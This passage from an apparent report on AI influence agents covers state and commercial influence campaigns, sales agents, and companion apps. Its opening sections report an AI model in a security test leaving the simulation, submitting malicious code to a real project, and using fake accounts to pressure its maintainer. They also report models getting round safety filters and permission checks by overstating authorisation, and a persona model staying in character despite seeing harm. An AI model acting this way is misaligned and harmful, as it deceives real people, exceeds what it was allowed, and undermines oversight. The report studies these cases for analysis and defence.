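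In the most serious case, the model went outside the simulation and submitted malicious code to a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says that the model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. One agent posed as several people who wanted the same thing, which is how a swarm creates false consensus, though here the audience was one person. The maintainer evidently objected, because Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the model as replying, "I don't think your warning is fair". The project didn't accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

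AISI discovered the problem on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving a testing system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge by several models. In ten runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

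The set-up contributed to the behaviour. The task called for hacking, the internet was available, and nobody had to approve the agent's steps. AISI said that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". But the set-up can't explain the differences between models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%). If those runs are among the 122, all the other models together did so in about 1% of theirs. Some of the other models may not have been capable enough to get that far, so the gap doesn't prove that they were better behaved.

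It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 knew that it was dealing with a real person. Its task took place in a simulated network, so it might have assumed that the maintainer was simulated too. To investigate this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate.

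The targets in the recreated tests really were simulated, so a model that ignored the statement that a target was real would have been correct. That leaves some room for the charitable reading, although a model that believed its target was simulated shouldn't also have said that the attack would do harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The original incident supports this recommendation, because the maintainer was real whatever the model had concluded. The researchers also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A supervisor who reads in an agent's reasoning that it thinks it is in a test may see no reason to intervene.

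Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models being more aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, tests will make agents look safer than they are when they deal with the public.

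Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Its September system card also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low rather than very low, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It reports milder cases from Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5.1. The model occasionally got around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

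The AISI incident has a similar explanation. People chose the goal and left the means open, and the agent, Mythos 5, used deception because a person was an obstacle to reaching that goal. Mythos 5 was not an influence agent. Its goal was to retrieve some data, so rules requiring supervision only for software with an influence goal would not have covered it. Any agent that can create accounts and write to strangers can manipulate them if that would help with its task.

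### A coding agent's revenge

In early 2026, outside any test, a coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The maintainer, Shambaugh, described this in a blog post, "An AI agent published a hit piece on me". Wilson and colleagues cite the episode as a documented case of "personality drift", which can happen when an agent is allowed to edit the file that describes its personality.

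This case happened outside a test environment, but it doesn't clearly show an agent turning to influence by itself. The target of an attack can easily show what an agent published, but not what its owner had told it to do. An owner who wants a combative agent can write that into its personality file, and such a description can strongly affect what an agent writes, as it did with the contrarian on Moltbook. An owner could also ask for the article directly. To attribute the attack to the agent, an investigator would need the original file, every later change to it, and the owner's messages from before publication.

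If the agent did rewrite its own personality, responsibility is divided in an unusual way. The owner made the change possible by giving the agent permission to edit its personality file, but may not have wanted the result or known about it. Someone who reviewed only the agent's code would have missed the change, much as a supervisor who reads only the flu agent's messages would miss a bad entry in its memory. OpenClaw's standard personality file tells the agent to inform its user if it changes the file, but an agent that can rewrite the file can also delete that instruction. Wilson and colleagues avoided the problem by giving none of their 13 agents permission to edit the file.

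## Political campaigns found on real platforms

Investigators who catch a political campaign that used AI can sometimes work out which tasks people did and which the AI did. So far they have mostly found people running campaigns with a lot of help from AI. A few cases from 2026 come closer to agents running campaigns by themselves, but nobody has published enough evidence to show how close.

The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report that describes nine influence operations. The people behind them included government officials, state media staff, an exiled opposition movement, and companies that sold influence to clients. They all used Claude, so Anthropic could read their requests and, in several cases, their internal plans.

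### Measuring how far a campaign spread

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several platforms without reaching real communities there, or several communities on one platform |
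| Three | Several platforms, with real people in several communities picking it up |
| Four | Beyond social media, into news outlets or broadcasting |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action |

None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

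The scale measures spread, so a story that every newspaper carries can reach Category Four even if nobody believes it. An agent that used private messages to talk 20 people out of voting would probably be rated Category One.

The two companies also seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI put one operation at the low end of Category Two because it was active on several platforms, with little evidence that real people had picked up its content. Anthropic rated a campaign in Bangladesh Category Three, although its videos also appeared on several platforms with no sign of a wider audience. A one-category difference between an Anthropic case and an OpenAI case therefore doesn't mean much.

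### Who did what

The table compares six of Anthropic's nine cases.

| Campaign | What the AI did | What people did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Turned talking points into scripts, posts, graphics and staff contracts | Supplied topics and messages for daily output, and worked through a radio station | Four: daily FM broadcasts, which local news outlets also carried |
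| Exiled Iranian opposition | Wrote posts using shared memory files, and impersonated an activist in live chats | Wrote the memory files, and reviewed content through editors, managers and a committee | Two: mainly the movement's own media and accounts |
| Operation linked to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Wrote briefings, reports and UN testimony under one persona, reused across hundreds of sessions | One person set the mission, managed five lines of work and funded about 300 fake influencer accounts | Three: several social media platforms |
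| Fake news in Bangladesh | Invented news stories in fixed batches | One person built the pipeline, then left it running with minimal oversight | Three: channels on several platforms, but no sign of a wider audience |
| French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Built the sites and chose the audiences and political slant | Two: little visible engagement |
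| Turkish technology company | Helped to build and run a system for profiling Malaysian voters and managing about 1,000 fake accounts | Designed and sold the system, and chose its targets | Two: no sign of spread to real communities |

The Russian operation had the most routine human direction. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, did most of the planning before opening Claude, then used it to produce finished material. Much of this went to Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group had created and funded in 2017, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The campaign owner also used Claude to help supervise employees. Claude wrote criteria for judging employees' articles, some of them political. The people running the operation scored the articles, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss.

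The Bangladeshi pipeline had the least supervision. One person set up a program that had Claude make up news favouring the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions of images to go with them. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The operation then turned the text into audio and video, and a second program queued the videos for YouTube. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the software read viewers' responses or changed its plans, so it wasn't an influence agent in the sense used here. It was more like the social bots of 2010, which also posted unsupervised.

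The exiled opposition's software was much closer to an agent. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, also known as the MEK, and its political front. Several people worked with a shared agent whose memory files listed approved sources, banned words and standing instructions, so it could keep producing content without anyone directing each session. The content also went through a formal approval process, passing from correctors to managers and needing a committee's agreement.

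That process checked content for the movement but did nothing to protect the people receiving it. The agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI. Anthropic doesn't say whether the committee saw the agent's replies. Iran prosecutes the MEK's supporters, so a conversation like this could put someone in danger. The operation still rates only Two because its material mostly stayed on its own outlets.

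In the UAE-linked case, a single file gave Claude the same persona in hundreds of sessions, along with the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world. One person ran the whole operation, which also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and journalists, and published human rights reports under a name copied from a real Swiss organisation. Anthropic attributes the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

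The operation also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In its overview of trends, Anthropic says ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in the case study it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats did hear the testimony, it may have mattered more than anything the 300 accounts posted.

Human editors don't necessarily make a campaign more truthful. Four of the users Anthropic banned had Claude sub-edit material they produced for Russian state media. In one case linked to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

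### Influence for sale

The French and Turkish companies sold influence to clients. LKM Company, the French agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but couldn't identify those customers.

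The Turkish company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri sold a system that covered all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Clients could track likes and views on a dashboard and choose how many artificial views a target should get. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official, but these came from the seller's own tools and Anthropic couldn't verify them. A company that sells views has an incentive to raise the dashboard figures even if the views don't influence voters.

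Selling influence also makes it harder to say who is responsible. A client decides what to promote, a company turns that into instructions, and software does most of the remaining work. Anthropic says this gives clients plausible deniability and lets people who couldn't build such an operation buy one. A client may not know that the company uses AI or how closely anyone supervises it.

Some of these suppliers also do ordinary marketing. A Kenyan operator who produced political posts in batches of 50 used the same template to advertise retail brands. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the UK that also seemed to be the work of a marketing company. If more campaigns come from suppliers like these, how closely people supervise the agents may depend mostly on what clients will pay for.

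### Agents that opened their own accounts

The strongest public claim that agents already run campaigns appeared in the *New York Times* on September 18, 2026. Frenkel and colleagues reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models. US officials and security researchers told them that hundreds of these agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false political posts, and coordinated their messages, all with minimal human interaction. The officials said it was one of the first times agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

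Frenkel and colleagues called the campaigns crude. According to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) ("The New Bot Army"), the Iranian network posed as Americans.

The best-documented case involves IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to *NYT*, the Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation, the company's network had roughly 1,000 AI-run accounts, which used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to post about the coming Israeli election. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

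IntelEye confirms much of this but disputes its purpose. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said the company doesn't run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said it had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement and weren't very successful.

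Posting on both sides is consistent with either a test or an influence campaign. LKM took both sides for money, and a campaign could also do so to start arguments. Outsiders can't tell which it was without seeing IntelEye's contracts or the instructions it gave its agents. Even if it was research, the agents took part in a real election debate in front of people who, like the Reddit users in the Zurich researchers' experiment, hadn't agreed to be studied.

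IntelEye's agents ran about 1,000 accounts on real platforms, which matters more than the company's motive in judging how much human help agents need. But people had bought the accounts, nine in ten of which didn't work, and the company wasn't impressed with the results.

### A small network and two false fronts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had made a similar general claim in August. It said some malicious users had embedded AI in automated systems that could "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post).

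An Iranian network that Meta removed around the same time was much less advanced. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026), a Greek summary of an Axios story, reports that the network had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Its operators posed as students, activists and graphic designers in American cities and used AI to make some of their content, including memes. The accounts gained about 79,400 followers. The operators also wrote to prominent politicians and news organisations to propose working together, but without success.

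In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that were more successful than most, a Russian one it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI rated them Five and Four, while few other campaigns it tracks have risen above Two, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

The Russians seem to have controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented leader named Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees did their research in good faith and apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. The employees wrote much of what the centre published. The operators mainly used ChatGPT for reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them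 create campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

Many people took part in Dark Clark, but the local employees couldn't act as a check on the campaign because nobody had told them its goal.

AI did contribute to the material that got attention. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which someone claiming to work for the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. Official denials are better evidence than likes that a claim has spread, because fake accounts can't produce them. However, a nervous government might deny a rumour that few people had heard.

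In the Bogus Bylines campaign, operators posing as seven invented journalists pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real editors. OpenAI found almost 100 published or syndicated articles at about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write the pitches and draft internal reports. OpenAI thought they looked like a company running the campaign for a client.

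OpenAI was most struck by how closely both operations "resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) had exposed another Russian front, where AI's role was also limited. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, ChatGPT helped write the promotional material that sent people to a supposed expert community's website, but didn't write the website's content. Some of the website's articles were years old or credited to the wrong authors.

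### Do autonomous campaigns already exist?

In their October paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. This is compatible with what US officials had said weeks earlier, that agents handled every stage of a campaign.

Schroeder and colleagues set a demanding standard for what counts as a swarm. A large volume of AI-generated political content doesn't qualify on its own, nor do fake accounts that repost central messages on a schedule or people who use AI to run many accounts.

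The paper sorts campaigns into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their material.
2. Accounts with distinct personas push a common message, largely under human direction.
3. Agents respond to engagement and change their messages or targets across accounts, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks among themselves.

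Most of the documented cases belong on the first two levels. The Russian radio operation and Dark Clark used AI mainly to help with writing and administration, while the French and Turkish companies managed networks of personas. The exiled opposition's agent had memory and answered people individually, which puts it partly on the third level, but a committee reviewed its content. The Bangladeshi pipeline is harder to place because it did only what the first level describes but ran with very little oversight. A campaign can therefore be low on the scale and still have almost no supervision.

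The campaigns reported in the *Times* may belong on the third level. Their agents reportedly opened accounts, posted and coordinated messages, which is more than any agent did in Anthropic's cases. But the published reports don't show whether the agents changed tactics when something failed, or how often people stepped in. "Minimal human interaction" could mean one instruction a month or an hour of corrections every morning. The officials also spoke anonymously, so other researchers can't check their evidence.

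Agents have probably done the routine work of some real campaigns after people set the goal, but no good public evidence shows that a group of agents has kept a large campaign going and improved its strategy without human help. This could change quickly. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the *Times* that agent-led campaigns would probably become more common as the technology spread. None of Anthropic's nine cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases may understate what a campaign owner could do now.

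### Autonomy or an audience

In Anthropic's cases, more autonomy didn't go with wider reach. A person directed the output of the Category Four campaign every day. The Bangladeshi pipeline, which had minimal oversight, reached Category Three, but so did three Iranian state institutions whose staff used Claude to plan campaigns and write manuals. The Kenyan operator, who gave the AI its topics and talking points, reached only Category One. These cases are too few to establish a statistical pattern.

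Established distribution better explains which campaigns reached people. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, including on radio and global television. Most of the other content attracted little or no genuine engagement. Experience may also partly explain the ratings of the radio operation and Dark Clark. Anthropic and OpenAI both found links to Politology, a successor to the influence business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who also financed the Internet Research Agency.

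Bogus Bylines offers something close to a controlled comparison, because the same operators used the same AI in two ways. They placed articles through real editors at outlets with substantial audiences, and they generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles were also longer and probably better, so distribution wasn't the only difference. CyberScoop notes that the articles also often drew few comments or reactions, so an established outlet may have given the operators an audience without much influence over it.

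Nimmo had made the same point about distribution when OpenAI published its first cases. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help with volume and translation, but not with the main difficulty of getting material in front of people in a credible way. The 2026 cases mostly support his view. The people behind those campaigns overcame that difficulty by using a radio station, state media, a research centre with real employees, or editors who accepted a pitch.

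The case for distribution is weaker than it looks. The Breakout Scale favours distribution by design, since a campaign reaches Category Four by appearing in news outlets or on the radio. An agent that gained the trust of several hundred people in private groups would get a low rating even if it changed most of their votes. Anthropic also stopped the French network before it could build an audience, while Radio Lengo Songo had existed for years. Some of the more automated campaigns might have found an audience with more time.

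Meta's case also shows that a campaign can build a following from scratch, without help from a radio station or a sympathetic editor. The 35 Iranian accounts averaged more than 2,000 followers each, though people ran them and some of the followers may have been fake. No published case so far shows an agent building followings like these across thousands of accounts. If one could, campaigns would rely less on established outlets.

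In the same September report, Anthropic describes autonomy and harm in cyberattacks as "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation cheaper, faster and larger, but several of the most serious attacks came from people who directed every step. The evidence on influence operations is more limited but fits that pattern.

### What investigators can and can't see

This section covers only campaigns that somebody caught, and companies choose which of their discoveries to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how common any kind of campaign is.

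The cases aren't independent. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI and the Russian radio operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner. Companies that share leads will tend to find similar campaigns, and the campaigns linked to Politology may involve some of the same people.

Each company also sees a different part of a campaign. Anthropic can watch someone plan an operation and write its material with Claude, but it depends on public sources and other companies to learn what happens to the material afterward. A platform such as Instagram can count posts, followers and replies, but a post looks much the same whether a committee approved it or an agent published it alone. *IO Factory* adds that outside researchers have limited access to platforms and fragmented data, and that important signs may become clear only after a campaign has ended.

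These gaps probably make developers' reports understate autonomy. Anthropic can find a long record of someone who directs Claude every day, but no developer has a record of someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. The campaigns in the *Times* used open-weight models. News coverage may overstate autonomy, because a campaign run entirely by agents is more newsworthy than a Russian office where people use ChatGPT to write reports to their boss.

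To compare how much human supervision a campaign had with how many people it reached, investigators would need both the owner's instructions and the platform's audience data. The instructions are especially hard to get when the campaign uses an open-weight model, because the only record of how much a person intervened may be on the owner's computers.

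## Influence agents in selling, fraud and companionship

An online shop has records of what the owner told the agent to do and what each visitor did next. Investigators of political campaigns rarely have both. The shop can also show the agent to only some visitors and compare what the two groups spend. Commerce therefore provides better evidence than politics on whether agents can persuade people without human help. But an agent can easily push too hard for a goal as measurable as sales, and customers see only their own conversations.

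### Selling without a salesperson

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments that a large international retail platform ran in 2023 and 2024. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, with no human involved. Among 44,614 customers, it raised spending by 16.3%. However, the control group got only an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable, so the experiment measured the effect of getting an answer at all and doesn't show whether it mattered that the answer came from an AI.

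This is also a good argument for sales agents. The platform had reserved its few human agents for problems after a sale, so the chatbot did work that nobody else was doing, at any hour and in every language. Product returns didn't increase and customer ratings didn't fall. Newer and less active shoppers responded most across the experiments, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these shoppers needed the information more or were easier to persuade. Two of the researchers had consulted for the company and a third had worked there.

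Another agent helped sellers contest chargebacks, which are customers' requests to have a payment reversed. The platform's own analysts found that it increased the success rate by 15% compared with human workers. Some of the customers who lost may have had a fair claim.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested Javo, an agent his company makes, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The experiment randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, Javo, or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, human staff also chatted with some of the visitors. Javo increased revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, and one with a person cost $3.40.

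The head of the company selling the product reported these results, with no independent statistical review or study registration. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% more than no agent, which would mean that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced the shops' revenue per visitor by about 6%. That would be surprising, given how much a far older chatbot helped the retail platform.

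People still did some of the work. The instructions for each site listed the offers the agent could make, its tone, and when to hand a customer to a person. Software checked prices, discounts and policy statements before a reply appeared. Weekly monitoring found unauthorised discounts on two sites, which led to pauses totalling five days. Auditors read 2,000 of Javo's roughly 452,000 conversations, plus any that software or a customer complaint had flagged. They found prohibited pressure tactics, such as false urgency or invented popularity, in 0.01% of its messages, which is probably only one or two in a sample of that size.

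No person approved individual replies, clearly because of the cost. If approving replies took half as much staff time as conducting the chat, each conversation would cost an extra $1.70, about 28 times what the agent costs. A shop would then have little reason to use the agent on a large scale.

Javo's training suggests that it may be possible to restrain a sales agent with a smaller loss in sales performance. One part of the training taught the model not to invent discounts or product claims. A version without that part scored slightly higher in simulated sales conversations, 7.13 out of 10 against 7.01, but completed only 58% of tasks in a test of following store policy, compared with 73%. The difference in sales scores could be chance, and if it is real, honesty lowered the score very little. However, a company that looked only at the sales score would have chosen the less restrained model.

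### Approving an advertisement

Advertisements take much less work to approve, because thousands of people can see the same text after one person has read it. In Facebook's advertising tool, for example, an advertiser writes an advertisement, an AI suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses, edits or ignores them. Meta's software then favours the versions that perform best.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a model for this tool on past clicks. They first built a second model that predicted which of two texts would get more clicks, then used its scores as rewards. The training aimed to maximise

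r − βK − αL

where r is the score for predicted clicks, K measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, L is the length of the text, and α and β set the size of the two penalties. Nothing in the formula directly rewards accuracy or a buyer who is happy with the purchase. In a ten-week trial in 2024 with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had an earlier one. They also created 18.5% more variations.

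The advertisers approved the wording, but past clicks had shaped the suggestions they saw. Rejecting one misleading sentence doesn't change what the model has learned to suggest to other advertisers.

It's less clear that working with an AI makes people's advertisements more effective. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), 1,258 people made advertisements with AI partners, and only the humans could submit the finished work. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found that working with an AI increased clicks by about 1% through better text, but found no clear overall effect once other influences were included.

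Approval also becomes impractical when every customer gets a different message. In one of the retail platform's experiments, the control group received about 2,000 distinct notifications written by people, while the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million. Staff could still approve the AI's instructions and read a sample of its messages, but they could not read them all.

### Shopping advice with a sponsor

A shopping assistant can steer customers without saying anything false. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or an AI assistant. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or the reader's taste. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they could identify the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no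 bias scored zero for identification.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
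| Assistant tried to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels helped people notice the promotion but didn't significantly reduce its effect. Hiding the intent to promote did reduce the effect, so an owner who wants to avoid notice loses some sales. Even with the intent hidden, the assistant sold far more sponsored books than the search page did.

People didn't seem to regret their choices much. Afterwards they could keep the book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept it whether or not the assistant had pushed them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. A retailer could reasonably argue that most customers were content, but people may feel differently about a loan or an insurance policy than about a free e-book.

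A supervisor who reads these conversations one at a time might find nothing wrong, since booksellers normally recommend good thrillers to people who like thrillers. The steering becomes obvious only when someone compares many conversations and finds that sponsored books, a fifth of the catalogue, account for three-fifths of the choices. The retailer can easily make that comparison, but a customer can't.

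Customers may also like an agent that costs them money. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which LLM agents negotiated significantly higher prices for phone plans than scripted agents did, yet customers rated the LLM agents as fairer and were more willing to return. Satisfaction scores, which many companies use to supervise sales staff, wouldn't have revealed the higher prices.

Owners may have a reason to hide that the seller is an AI. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which undisclosed chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient workers did, but early disclosure cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Javo told visitors that it was an AI and still matched human staff, so the effect of disclosure may have shrunk as people got used to chatbots. But the products and customers were also different, and visitors who disliked AI could choose not to open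 the chat.

### One template for a minister and a shop

The Kenyan operator in Anthropic's September report used Claude to write tweets that would look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. Under a separate marketing persona, the operator used the same template, word for word, for retail brands, to make a promotional message look like a series of unprompted tweets.

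The operator chose the core political messages, and Claude produced content in volume and made it appear authentic. Anthropic says the case fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to shape public discussion.

The tweets about the minister and those about the shops deceived readers in the same way, by making a paid message look like public opinion. But an election monitor would probably look only for the first set, and a consumer watchdog only for the second. Rules that apply only to political content would exclude half of this business, even though the operator would have to change only the client's name to switch from one kind of content to the other.

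### Paying to talk to a persona

In May 2025, a convincing artificial personality still needed people to run it. *The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025) describes Aitana López, an AI-generated fitness enthusiast whose agency reportedly earned up to €10,000 a month from her. Agency staff designed and managed everything she did. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera wrote that no fully AI-generated influencer existed yet.

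Less than a year later, a fraudulent dating business was using agents for most of its conversations. According to Anthropic, an app studio based in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person, or nearly seven a day. Users had a limited message allowance and paid for more, so the business made money by keeping them talking.

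The studio also recruited gig workers, about one for every three AI personas. To convince users that the apps were authentic, the workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. For text messages, a smaller model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

The worker who chose each of those replies was nominally a human in the loop, but their job was to make the fraud believable. The studio paid workers for each message, call and follow, which gave them no reason to slow a conversation down or warn the other person.

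Claude didn't provide a reliable check either. Its instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that users were paying or that the studio had told them the personas were human. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic could identify the fraud by connecting the conversations with the business behind them, but a reviewer who had only the conversations might have thought the service was lawful.

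The number of messages shows that agents can keep up personal conversations on a scale that would otherwise need a large staff. This is more direct evidence than the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, though it lacks a comparison group. The message count also doesn't show how much money people lost or how many formed a real attachment. The business still needed human staff when users wanted proof that a real person was there.

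Companies and the police both have reason to act against fraud. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an October operation by 15 technology companies and police from ten countries against West African scam networks. But a companion app that openly sells conversation with an AI is usually lawful, even if it also earns more when users feel unable to leave.

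### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support, often over months. Many make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave.

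The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, with the user saying goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which suggests that the manipulation is a design choice rather than a necessary part of companion software. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in many ways.

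The apps' replies were real, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the researchers supplied the goodbyes, which the abstract calls "real farewells". Each conversation started with no history between the app and the user, so the results don't show what an app might do with a year of a user's confidences in its memory.

To see whether the replies worked, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The table compares the effect of each type of reply with how common it was among the manipulative replies in the apps.

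| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something it still wants to tell | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Acts as if it won't let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
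| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People mostly stayed because they were curious, or annoyed enough to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many remained polite even though the program was ignoring their wishes.

The most common tactic in the apps was one of the least effective in the experiment. If companies had carefully optimised these replies to keep people talking, the replies would probably contain more hints and fewer complaints. Some of the clinginess may instead come from models imitating needy characters in fiction, or from the people who create characters on these platforms. However, the participants had known their companion for only 15 minutes, and pleading might work much better on someone who has confided in it for a year.

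Companies have a reason for restraint. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, and more likely to think the company legally liable. Needy and coercive replies provoked the strongest reactions. Companies might therefore drop those replies but keep the hints, which held people longest and drew the fewest complaints. Only 4% of the people who wrote back after a hint reacted negatively.

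Replies designed to make leaving harder also undermine supervision. In a private conversation with a companion, the user is often the only person monitoring the agent, and the user's ability to stop the agent by leaving is the one human control that works in every conversation.

### When users want the relationship

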